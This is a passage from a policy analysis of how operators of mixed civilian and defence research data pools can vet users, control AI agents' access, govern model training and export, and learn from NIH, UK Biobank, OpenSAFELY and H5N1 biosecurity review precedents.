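Approving people rather than projects is quicker because they don't have to apply for each study, but the operator learns less about what they are doing. A virologist approved this way could move from vaccine design to a much more worrying question without applying again. Project approval gives the operator a description to compare with the user's later behaviour, and a list of datasets to check for the aggregation effect. The operator still needs to check the person, since someone with bad intentions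 can write a good project description.

The Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) proposal from Bloomfield and colleagues includes checks on both users and projects. It would require "identity accreditation" at BDL-2, approval of the use at BDL-3 and pre-screening at BDL-4.

Judd proposes a single credential and a single data-use agreement for biological data across US agencies, with early talks about adding defence data later. Researchers would no longer have to prove who they are to each agency, and officials could withdraw a credential everywhere at once. However, one agency's mistake would spread to all the others. A shared credential would be safer if it only confirmed a person's identity and each agency still approved sensitive projects itself.

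### NTI's managed-access framework

The most detailed recent guidance on checking users in biology comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels. The checks depend on the level and on whether the user downloads the model or only queries it through a hosted service.

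| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may query it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to access it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
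| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to access it |

A user must have a working email address or phone number and a link to a suitable institution or group to count as identifiable and legitimate. An institutional email address or a reasonable explanation can show this link. If users must also have a reason for access, the host confirms their identity by a call or an official document, and looks for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. If access requires a specific project, the host checks the plans, for example by reading the grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the work.

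These checks apply to data with little change, because the host is asking the same questions about the person. A defence engineer may have no publications to check, so the host of a mixed pool would rely more on the employer and the contract. The framework's limits on passing tools to others also apply to data. For the two highest levels, Carter and Butchello recommend licences that forbid any further sharing.

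The framework's risk levels apply less well to datasets, because they depend partly on whether a tool works across many organisms or can produce new designs, and a dataset does neither until someone trains a model on it. One risk factor, the use of new experimental data instead of public data, does apply directly. For pathogen data, an operator could use BDLs to rank the hazard and NTI's checks to decide who qualifies.

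The lighter checks for hosted tools need more caution when applied to data pools. Carter and Butchello accept less proof from people who never receive the model, because a host can watch queries and refuse suspicious ones. The nearest equivalent for data is to let users run code inside the pool's own system. But users could then take much of the data away in the weights of a model trained there, so lighter checks make sense only if the operator also controls what leaves the system.

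The framework could also exclude legitimate users. Experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello warned that tests of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Small laboratories may not have the staff to keep up the checks. US national laboratories said they had the staff, but some interviewees thought foreign scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government, a problem Genesis would have even if its vetting were fair and fast.

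### The record of NIH's committees

NIH's committees receive about 4,430 requests a year from 1,123 investigators, or roughly four each. NIH estimates that an application takes the investigator 45 minutes and the signing official 30, but the wait for access is much longer. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes how a childhood-cancer project in California collected data from NIH and other repositories. A simple application took two to three months on average, and a complicated one took up to six. Some of the delay arose inside the project's own university, whose lawyers had to review the agreements.

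Learned and colleagues also found it hard to tell what they were applying for. They waited a few months for a European archive's permission to use a dataset, then discovered that it held the wrong type of genetic data. The data they wanted was in another, mislabelled dataset. Better catalogue entries would have prevented this without weakening any security check. In a separate case, a data owner refused their request in January 2018 because the data was moving to a cloud platform, and it still wasn't there in March 2019. Bloomfield and colleagues report a more serious complaint, that some decisions on access to genetic data seem arbitrary or aimed at blocking disfavoured research.

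An earlier survey, *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014), found similar waits for dbGaP. Of 80 users, 30 had their data within three months of starting their first application, and another 30 within three to four months. More recent papers give shorter times. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* (2025) reports that approval for data from three health studies takes three to nine weeks, and *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* (2026) reports that the committee usually takes several weeks to respond. The process may have become faster, but these are estimates for particular datasets and may leave out the time an applicant's own institution takes.

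Committees seem to approve most requests. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, approved 199 of 215 requests (93%) for data from one screening trial between 2012 and 2016, and 214 of 240 (89%) for another. It rejected the others mainly because the data could not answer the proposed question. Most applicants were probably honest, so these rates don't mean that the reviewers were careless, but they are also almost no evidence of whether the reviewers would have recognised a dishonest applicant.

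A mixed pool could overload its committee quickly. If each of the 297 Genesis projects made four requests a year, like the average NIH investigator, the total would be:

297 × 4 = 1,188 requests a year, or about 99 a month

*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a 2024 survey of data access committee members around the world, found that 57% of committees received fewer than ten requests a month and only 17% received more than 100. Over a third required the full committee to handle every request. Most members said this work was not explicitly in their job description. A pool with 100 requests a month would need paid reviewers and a quick route for routine cases.

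NIH has since let outside collaborators join one application instead of filing identical copies, and investigators whose projects haven't changed can use a simpler renewal. It has also tightened its rules by setting common standards for its controlled-access repositories (NIH, 2025). These standards took effect in stages up to February 2026.

In December 2025, a further proposal from NIH (2025) listed minimum tests for controlled access: reviewing requests in advance, confirming identities, restricting sharing with certain countries and meeting a security standard. A repository that only asks users to register would not qualify. The proposal cites GAO's advice that NIH should actively monitor whether researchers follow the rules. The proposal would also limit NIH's genomic data-sharing policy to human data, so operators would need another basis for restricting pathogen sequences.

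### The 2025 bar on users in certain countries

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled repositories since 4 April 2025. NIH also ended existing projects there, a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech. An earlier audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls*, found that NIH did not consider the risk from foreign investigators when it gave them access.

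A rule that bases access on an institution's location is easy to apply and avoids judging researchers by their nationality. But it excludes honest scientists, such as cancer researchers in China who relied on an NIH statistics database, along with dishonest ones. It also can't stop an approved user in an allowed country from passing data on, so an operator would still need to monitor users after approving them.

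### Misuse after approval at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, discovered in April 2026 that someone was offering its participants' data for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. According to UK Biobank's *A message to our participants*, the charity had made the data available to researchers at three academic institutions, and there had been no cyberattack. Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba* reported that accredited organisations had downloaded the data, and that at least one of the three listings appeared to cover every participant. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank received no reports of any sales.

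The data had no names or addresses, but The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* noted that experts think someone could re-identify people from it. An investigation in March had already found that UK Biobank data had leaked dozens of times through GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The institutions had passed the access checks and signed a contract. UK Biobank could suspend them under that contract but could not retrieve the copies. Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026) cited an earlier report that MI5, the UK security service, had raised concerns about Chinese researchers' access and that the government had approved it anyway. The three institutions were in China, so a bar like NIH's would have excluded them, but it would not have stopped researchers in other countries from putting files on GitHub by mistake.

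UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and took its whole research platform offline. It then limited the files that users could export and monitored what they took more closely. The platform was still reopening in stages in December, when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* promised to explain what researchers could take off the new platform. Useful research using thousands of volunteers' data had to wait because of a few users, which is a good reason for an operator to be able to cut off one project without closing the pool.

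Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that oversight should continue after approval, in proportion to the risk, and that institutions should answer for what later happens to the data. This seems right, because the misuse began after a committee would normally have stopped checking. But continued oversight would add work for committees that are already slow, so operators would have to automate routine monitoring and save people's time for unusual cases.

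### Cleared users, companies and foreign partners

In a mixed pool, some users have security clearances and others don't. A clearance means that a government trusts someone with secrets, not that the person needs a particular dataset, so US classification rules also require a "need to know". A clearance also doesn't show that a missile engineer can handle viral data safely. Ukraine's Brave1 requires a clearance for access to its drone images. That suits a defence collection, but a pool that also holds pathogen data would need a separate check on the project.

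Shared projects make access harder to control. A cleared user could put a chart from a restricted dataset into a workspace that uncleared colleagues can open. An uncleared user who searches the catalogue for an alloy and gets the reply "access denied" also learns that a restricted dataset on it exists, so operators may have to hide some entries altogether.

Requests from companies that serve both markets, such as a firm that sells thermal cameras to fire brigades and armies, are also difficult to judge. The operator could approve only the team that works on the rescue camera. A large contractor might be able to keep that team separate, but a start-up with 20 employees probably couldn't, because the same engineers would write software for both products. In that case, the operator could judge the request by the most sensitive product the data might reach. This is safer, but one small military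 contract could make it harder for a company to get data for civilian work.

An approved company's foreign ties can also change. A foreign investor may buy the company, or an employee may move abroad and keep working remotely. The operator needs to hear about these changes when they happen, because waiting for the next renewal could leave a barred owner with access for months.

Sometimes a user needs an answer but not the underlying data. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the country. The laboratory runs scenarios for federal agencies and briefs them on the results without giving them the model. Operators of a mixed pool could do the same for uncleared or foreign partners, although the laboratory's experience suggests this would be limited because each run needs so much computing that few are possible.

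### When a project's purpose changes

Suppose a company gets approval to train a model on thermal video to find lost hikers. Eight months later, an army hires the company to adapt the model to find soldiers. Nobody lied on the application, the staff are the same, and the company has opened no new files, so access logs would show nothing unusual.

An annual renewal would catch a new funder, customer or use only if the company reported it. Even if every company reported honestly, the operator would learn of a change six months late on average, assuming changes happen evenly through the year. NIH's simpler renewal is for projects that haven't changed, and a company might sincerely choose it because the research looks the same to its engineers. A better agreement would require the company to notify the operator before making any such change, and would suspend access to the affected data until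 someone had reviewed it.

Changing a project's user can also change its purpose. NIH lets an investigator transfer a project to a colleague at the same institution, and its new system lets the signing official do this without a request from the investigator. This is sensible when someone leaves for another job, but in a mixed pool the colleague might work in a defence laboratory on the same campus. A transfer should therefore trigger a new check on both the person and the project.

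The data's owners may also object. Patients who gave samples for medical research might not accept a military use, even a harmless one. When institutions deposit data with NIH, they state any limits on its use, and staff enter those limits into the system that handles requests. A mixed pool could likewise record whether an owner allows military use, forbids it or wants to decide each time. The same record could cover civilian uses of military data, as when British companies adapt a sensor trained partly on Ukrainian battlefield data to protect railways.

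If the operator refuses the new purpose, it can easily end the company's access to the video. But the company will still have a model trained on the video, so the agreement has to cover the model from the start.

### AI agents that request data for a person

An AI agent usually works through the account or access key of the person who started it, so it has that person's permissions, which are often broader than it needs. If an engineer is allowed to open 40 datasets and asks an agent to compare two of them, the agent could search all 40 unless someone restricts it. A safer rule is to give the agent access only to data that the person is allowed to open, the project covers and the task requires.

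Agents that serve a team need a stricter rule. They should use only data that everyone who can see the answer is allowed to open. Suppose only one of five team members may open a classified dataset. If the agent reads it for that member and then answers a question from another, it may reveal classified information even though nobody has broken into the system. The same rule applies to the platform's own agents, which may have wider access than any user.

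In 2026, some rules apply to AI agents through the people who use them. NIH's agreement forbids use by anyone the application doesn't name, and investigators who use an outside cloud service must attest that it meets NIH's security standards. NIH has also restricted the use of controlled data for generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing Security Measures for NIH Controlled-Access Data*. A researcher who lets a commercial agent read restricted genomes could therefore break the rules even if the research is approved.

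The NTI framework mentions automated users only briefly. A few of the experts interviewed thought that hosting a tool and checking its users could help keep out large language models and other "bots". That approach suits a small repository but not Genesis, where AI agents are meant to work on the data. As of May 2026, Genesis still had to decide how an agent's access should differ from a person's.

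AI agents also make it harder to screen and monitor people. They can write plausible project descriptions in seconds, so a well-written application is weaker evidence that the applicant knows the field. They may open more files in an hour than a researcher does in a month, which would make monitoring based on human habits less reliable. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting how much data a user can retrieve in a given time, and warn that alarms for unusual activity lack good baselines. Separate baselines for agents would help, but the operator has to know which requests come from agents.

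Each AI agent should have its own identifier in the logs, linked to a named person and an approved project. The agent could prepare an application, but the person and the institution should sign it. Any agents it starts should have no more access than it does. When the person leaves the project, the operator should cancel the person's account and the agents' keys, and stop any jobs still running.

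## Controlling what is trained on the data and what leaves

A trusted research environment reduces the risk of leaks like the one at UK Biobank by keeping the data in place. Users bring their code to a secure computing system, and only checked results may leave. Health researchers mostly take away tables and graphs, but AI developers usually want to take away a trained model, which is much harder to check.

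### The Five Safes

Many British environments follow the Five Safes, which several national health research bodies adopted in 2020, according to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*. The scheme divides the access decision into five questions. The middle column below paraphrases OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access*, a guide to an English platform for research on patient records. The last column suggests what a mixed pool would have to add.

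| Part | Question for patient records | Extra question for a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| People | Do the researchers have training, and do they understand their duties? | Who employs them, and may they legally see this data? |
| Projects | Does the project make good use of the data? | Could it produce a capability of concern? |
| Data | Could someone identify a patient? | What could a model learn from these datasets together? |
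| Settings | Do technical controls limit access? | Can the system train a large model without letting data or weights out? |
| Outputs | Do the results still carry any risk? | Would the results or weights give someone else a dangerous ability? |

### From login to release

Suppose a researcher wants to use OpenSAFELY to find out whether a drug raises the risk of stroke. According to OpenSAFELY, she first needs approval for the project. She then writes her code and tests it on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes no real patients. When the code works, she logs in to a website and asks to run it. The code runs inside the systems of the companies that hold the records, and she never sees the records.

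She views the results in a tool called Airlock, checks them for anything that might identify a patient, and fills in a form explaining each file. Two trained checkers then approve each file, reject it or ask for changes, and nothing leaves until both approve. Most checks take less than 30 minutes, and most requests less than seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). The institute, part of Oxford University, helps run the platform. A permanent public log shows who ran which code and when, and what left.

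The National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a US collection that began with COVID-19 records, lets approved users analyse patient-level records inside a cloud system, or "enclave". For the most detailed records, which keep treatment dates and postcodes, N3C requires affiliation with a US institution, a signed agreement, security and ethics training, and an approved request. A less sensitive version shifts each hospital's dates by up to 180 days. Contributing institutions also share in decisions about the enclave, and *The N3C governance ecosystem* credits this arrangement with overcoming barriers to data sharing.

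OpenSAFELY's design is better for a mixed pool's most sensitive data because users can't memorise or photograph records they never see. But developers often need to look at examples to find out why a model is failing, and dummy data won't contain the fault. Classified projects also couldn't publish a log of all their code, since it could reveal what a weapons laboratory is working on, but an independent inspector with a clearance could read the log instead.

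### Scale and cost

By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the English platform for more than 200 projects, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). NHS England agreed in October 2023 to pay £4 million a year for 50 projects a year and some changes to the platform, which works out at up to £80,000 a project. The Bennett Institute's *Some reflections about funding* (2025) adds that Wellcome, a charity, is giving £17 million over seven years. The team had earlier nearly shut the platform down several times because most research funders were set up to pay for papers, not shared infrastructure.

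N3C is larger, with records on more than 19.8 million patients in December 2025, according to *More common than we thought*, a study that used them. *Associations between COVID-19 therapies and outcomes in rural and urban America*, which also used the records, reports that over 4,000 researchers have access. The enclave runs on software from Palantir, which received a $36 million contract in 2020, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NIH expands enclave for COVID-19 data with $36M Palantir contract* (2020). A follow-on contract was worth up to $59.5 million over two years, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Gets $60M NIH Contract to Continue Centralized Data Support* (2021).

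Keeping everything in one place also means that one administrative decision can stop every project. When the US health department decided to consolidate its computing platforms, N3C was among the first programmes affected. Slides from *N3C Community Forum* (2026), by NCATS, the NIH centre that runs N3C, describe staff working through a government shutdown to back up 80 terabytes of health data. The platform reopened on 2 March 2026, according to Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened* (2026). In late July, NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum* (2026) still described the programme as reopening, with access to the COVID-19 data restored. A pool whose users can't take copies therefore needs a tested plan for moving their work.

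### Has any environment hosted a large training run?

Bloomfield and colleagues want trusted research environments for the most hazardous pathogen data, but acknowledge that existing ones are unproven for large AI training runs. As of October 2025, the *Permitted Methods Policy* of OpenSAFELY, one such environment, ruled out neural networks and large language models, and even simpler methods such as random forests, unless a user had exceptional permission. The policy is based on the cost of computing, the difficulty of checking outputs, privacy, and support from patients and doctors.

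The closest example is Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health. University researchers trained it inside NHS England's secure environment on de-identified data from 57 million people. Both the model and the data stayed under NHS control, according to UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. Becaris Publishing puts the training data at more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Although large for health research, this dataset is small for AI. Evo 2 trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, roughly a thousand times as many items, though events and letters aren't directly comparable.

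*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health, 2025) reported that NHS England paused Foresight in June 2025 after a joint committee of two doctors' organisations said nobody had told it about the use of records collected for COVID-19 research. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still listed the project as paused in July 2026. The dispute was about whether this was a proper use of the data, and making the computers more secure wouldn't resolve that. Training a defence model on medical records from a mixed pool could well provoke a much angrier dispute.

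Computing for larger models would probably require special clusters or a partnership with a big cloud company, as Bloomfield and colleagues note. A rough estimate for a model like the larger Evo 2, which needed about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, assumes chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour:

2.2 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 5.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 1.5 million chip-hours ≈ $3 million

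One successful run would therefore cost more than half of what NHS England pays for a year of OpenSAFELY, not counting failed runs, storage or staff. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with usage fees covering part of its running costs.

### Why model weights are hard to check

If a table shows that three people in a village have a rare disease, a checker can spot the row and ask for it to be removed. A file of model weights has no equivalent row, because what the model learned depends on how the weights work together. The larger Evo 2 model has 40 billion weights, and a checker would learn almost nothing by reading them one by one.

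Specialists can examine a model by running it, but few research environments employ them. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* concludes that checking models for leaks is "very much a specialist activity", although managers need to understand the basic risk.

A model's weights can carry two kinds of sensitive information. The model may memorise records, which someone can extract with the right queries. It may also learn a general skill, such as recognising camouflaged vehicles. Operators of health data environments mainly worry about memorised records, because the research is meant to produce general skills, such as spotting tumours. In a mixed pool, the general skill may be the danger, and a model could have a dangerous skill even if it passes every test for memorised records.

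### Keeping, testing or releasing a model

The safest option is to keep a model's weights inside the environment where it was trained. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* lets researchers train models in its environment and take out test statistics and suitable outputs, but never the models. Genomics England won't approve a project that aims to export one. UK LLC (2026), which links data from long-running health studies, also forbids researchers to bring in pre-trained models. This removes another source of risk, but researchers must train their models from scratch. Genomics England allows pre-trained models in after a review.

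An operator who keeps a model's weights can still refuse a user, correct a mistake or delete the model. But this doesn't suit a developer who needs to run the model elsewhere, such as in an interceptor drone that may lose its connection. A user who collects enough of the model's answers can also train an imitation with some of its ability, so the operator has to limit and record queries as well as downloads.

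The second option is to test the model and release it if it passes. HIC, a Scottish health data service, asks researchers in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* to document each step of their analysis. Staff then use the model's type and training settings to try to judge how safe it is to release. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* covers controls before the project, during it and at release. Starting early makes sense because a team that learns only at the end that its model can't be released has wasted the training.

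Those checks are mostly about privacy. To test for a dangerous ability, the operator could compare the model with one trained without the restricted data. Testers should also train the operator's model further, because recipients may do so and recover missing abilities. If the tests find a dangerous ability, the operator has good reason to keep the model inside. Finding none is weaker evidence in favour of release, because the testers may have missed something. The operator should also consider that nobody can recall the weights after an open release.

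The third option is to release the model under conditions. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers share trained models unless the model could retrieve or generate data on individual participants, or otherwise substitute for access to UK Biobank's data. Researchers must also return the learned parameters to UK Biobank, which can offer them to others. Sharing models this way spreads the benefits, but the researchers who want to share a model also decide whether it is safe to share. A contract binds only the people who sign it, so it offers little protection once the weights leak.

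Whether a trained model may leave should depend on the data it was trained on. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of raw weights from models trained on high-hazard content. They also propose safety tests before a model leaves, so they presumably expect some models trained on less hazardous data to leave.

### Controls for each Biosecurity Data Level

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest requiring no controls at BDL-0. Each higher tier keeps the controls of the tier below and adds more. The table lists the main controls by the tier where they first appear.

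| First tier | Control | What it does | Weakness or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-1 | Audit logs | Record who opened or changed data | Must work across every tool and store; staff resist the extra work |
| BDL-1 | Anomaly detection | Flags unusual behaviour, such as a sudden surge in downloads | Lacks good baselines, so it raises false alarms |
| BDL-1 | Download limits | Cap the data a user can take in a given time | Suit only research that doesn't need data in bulk |
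| BDL-1 | Risk scoring | Rates a job before it runs and stops or refers risky ones | Blocks honest work if the criteria are poor |
| BDL-2 | Hardware keys | Require a physical device at login | Confirm who has the key, not what they intend |
| BDL-2 | Watermarks | Hide a mark in data so that officials can trace a leak | Hard to preserve through edits; may reduce data quality |
| BDL-3 | Confidential computing | Hides data from others, even administrators, while a job runs | Needs costly, specialised hardware; lasting concealment is unsolved |
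| BDL-3 | Behavioural biometrics | Recognise users by how they type and move the cursor | Need months of records for each user |
| BDL-3 | Decoys | Plant fake data that honest users have no reason to open | Honest researchers may use it by accident |
| BDL-4 | Federated learning | Trains misuse detectors across institutions without pooling raw data | Needs trust, compatible systems and agreed oversight |

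Bloomfield and colleagues don't name a weakness for hardware keys, so the one given here is an inference. They also list facial recognition at BDL-4 without discussing its drawbacks.

Download limits are poorly suited to AI training because a developer may need the whole collection, while a researcher studying one virus may need only a few hundred sequences. The operator must either waive the limit for the developer or have the training done where the data is held, which the proposal requires only at BDL-3 and above. At BDL-2, an approved user could therefore still download a large dataset, and the logs would record the download but not how the data was used afterwards.

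One watermarking method changes DNA letters without changing the resulting protein, so translating the DNA into protein sequences removes the mark. A genome model, however, may learn from the altered letters, in which case the mark has slightly corrupted its training data.

Confidential computing helps when the operator doesn't trust the cloud company or its own administrators, but it doesn't address the risk that an approved user's finished model has learned something dangerous. Controls on outputs matter more for that risk than anything in the table.

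### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as training a model with added noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. For any set of possible results R, the procedure must satisfy:

P[M(D) in R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in R] + δ

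The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Adding or removing one record therefore changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is e, or about 2.7. If a result has a 10% probability without a patient's record, its probability with the record must lie between about 3.7% and 27%. Anyone who sees the result learns little about whether the patient was in the data.

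In differentially private training, developers limit how far each record can move the model's weights, and they add random noise at each step. Bloomfield and colleagues cite research on this method when they call for measures to stop users extracting training data.

However, the method deliberately preserves patterns that many records share. Suppose a maintenance log records 1,000 failures of a certain part, a total that is already public, and 900 of them grounded a military aircraft. One record changes the count of 900 by at most one, so with ε = 1 the operator can add random noise that averages about one in size and publish a figure such as 899 or 902. A reader cannot reliably tell whether a particular failure is in the log, but can still see that a failure of this part usually grounds the aircraft.

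The guarantee also weakens for groups. With δ = 0, the factor for k records is e^(kε), so for ten records and ε = 1 it is:

e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

Hiding the whole pattern would take noise in the hundreds, which would make the log useless to the engineers who maintain the aircraft. The same applies to measurements of thousands of virus variants, where differential privacy can hide any one measurement while a model still learns the general link between a virus's sequence and its behaviour.

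Privacy tools are therefore only partly useful here. Differential privacy helps when the secret is in one record or a few, such as the location of a single site. Rules that hide small counts have a similar limit. N3C obscures counts below 20 patients, but such a rule would not stop a dangerous finding based on 900 variants, which is more reliable because the number is large. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest storing numerical summaries of sequences rather than the sequences themselves where feasible. This may protect a patient, but a good summary could still contain what a model needs to learn.

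Logs, identity checks and keeping data in place carry over better because they don't depend on what the secret is. Output checking carries over if the checkers change. Bloomfield and colleagues propose extending it to block dangerous sequences, laboratory instructions and advice on optimisation. The checkers would have to understand biology or weapons as well as statistics, and they may need much longer than 30 minutes.

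### The Department of Energy's open-weight plan

On 7 August 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce scientific models with openly released weights in fields including materials, energy, fusion and biology. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee AI, a US company that builds open models. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model with around a trillion parameters and an open release planned for later in the year. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* lists computer code, experiments, simulations, materials and energy as the first areas of work, but does not list biology.

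The plan includes some checks before data enters the programme. The department's own materials must first pass its release review, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). Outside contributors initially submit only a description and specify how others may handle their material. The Department of Energy (2026) then assesses applications through five "gates": scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. Reviewers could raise a hazard at several of these gates, but none is specifically about what a model might learn to do.

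The timetable was also short. The first application window closed a week after the launch, and successful applicants had two more weeks to deliver their data. The department expects further deadlines about every three months, which would give it a chance to add a hazard check.

A release review that considers items one at a time can miss the aggregation effect. Ten thousand harmless logs from materials laboratories could together teach a model how to get a difficult process to work, even if a reviewer was right to clear each one. Arcee says the most useful material is often messy, with partial runs, errors and failures that polished tests leave out. Published papers usually omit these details too, so dull-looking logs may contribute more to a model than they appear to.

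The release will include the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations. The department acknowledges that open weights don't remove the need for permissions, evaluations and audit logs, and leaves enforcement to the institution responsible for the work. That is reasonable for a national laboratory, but a stranger who downloads the model may not enforce these safeguards. The planned human approval of safety and security decisions is part of the system around the model, and anyone with the weights can run the model without that system. The launch announcement and guidance for contributors don't specify a level of dangerous ability at which the department would withhold a model.

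Such a release could undo limits on access to the pool. The American Science Cloud admits only approved research teams, but anyone may download an open model. If restricted data helped to train it, people who would have been refused access could use the model to obtain some of the knowledge in that data. They may also fall outside federal oversight. Open weights make it easy for private scientists to combine federal models with their own laboratory work. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, asked how rules for federally funded research would apply to scientists who do this.

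The release review should keep restricted datasets out, but their contents could still get in indirectly. The programme is seeking expert demonstrations, worked examples and complete research workflows. A scientist might base one of these on restricted results, or write it using a model trained on restricted data. The Department of Energy already plans to keep digital records of where Genesis data comes from. For open models, those records should also name the datasets and models used to produce each contribution.

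Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling hazardous data makes open models less risky to release. Their argument supports the department's plan only if that data also stays out of the models. The department could train open models only on material it would be willing to publish as a combined collection, and test them before release. Inside the platform, approved teams could still use models trained on restricted data.

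## What biosecurity review committees have and have not caught

Anyone who reviews a dataset or a trained model for dangerous abilities has to predict what other people could do with it. Biosecurity committees in the United States have made similar predictions about laboratory experiments for about twenty years. Their cases mostly involved living pathogens, not training data, but the procedure is much the same. A researcher describes the work, someone decides whether it needs a special review, and if it does, a panel weighs the likely benefits against the possible harm.

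### The advisory board and the H5N1 papers

In 2004, the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after its chair, Gerald Fink. According to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), the report described the risks of dual-use research in the life sciences and recommended ways to review "experiments of concern". The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which helped establish the category of dual-use research of concern (DURC). The board is advisory and cannot stop an experiment or a publication.

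The best-known case for biosecurity review committees began in autumn 2011. Groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. *Science* and *Nature* planned to publish the results. Few people had caught H5N1, but the estimated death rate among known cases was about 60%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

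In December 2011, the NSABB advised the journals to leave details out of two H5N1 studies because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that NIH, which had funded both studies, agreed, and that the journals held the papers back even though the advice was not binding. The board wanted the journals to publish brief announcements and give the full data and methods only to vetted experts, an early proposal for tiered access to hazardous data.

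The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts and new information from the researchers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. The Dutch government separately required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript.

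One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, accused officials of biasing the second vote. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* described his six-page letter to NIH. CIDRAP belongs to the research centre that Osterholm directs, but other outlets also reported the dispute. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* explained that officials had effectively removed the option of restricted access, leaving members to choose between full publication and none. MDedge's *controversy over h5n1 flu continues* noted that Anthony Fauci, who had called on the board to reconsider, ran the institute that sponsored both studies.

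An agency that had paid for the work also helped to frame the question about its risks, which was a structural conflict of interest whatever anyone's motives. The second decision may still have been right, since the manuscripts had changed, the researchers had supplied new evidence, and a group convened by the World Health Organization had also favoured publication.

The board recognised the hazard only after the researchers had finished the experiments and written up the results, by which time all its choices were poor. A data pool with a working access system could restrict who sees such data, an option the board no longer had in 2012, but only if someone deposits the data there before sending it to a journal.

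### The DURC policies and their lists

The government published its first DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting. That policy directed federal agencies to look for risky projects in the research they funded. A second policy, in 2014, gave duties to the institutions doing the research. Both policies relied on a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and a list of seven effects that an experiment might have, such as making a pathogen more harmful.

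Reviewers first asked whether a project used a listed agent, then whether they could reasonably expect it to produce one of the seven effects, and finally whether someone could directly misuse the results to pose a significant threat. If all three answers were yes, the institution wrote a plan to reduce the risks, and the funding agency had to approve it.

NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). These figures cover only the first test. Agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, also counted the projects that met the full definition and described the measures to make them safer. They sent this information to the White House but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell how often the policies changed an experiment.

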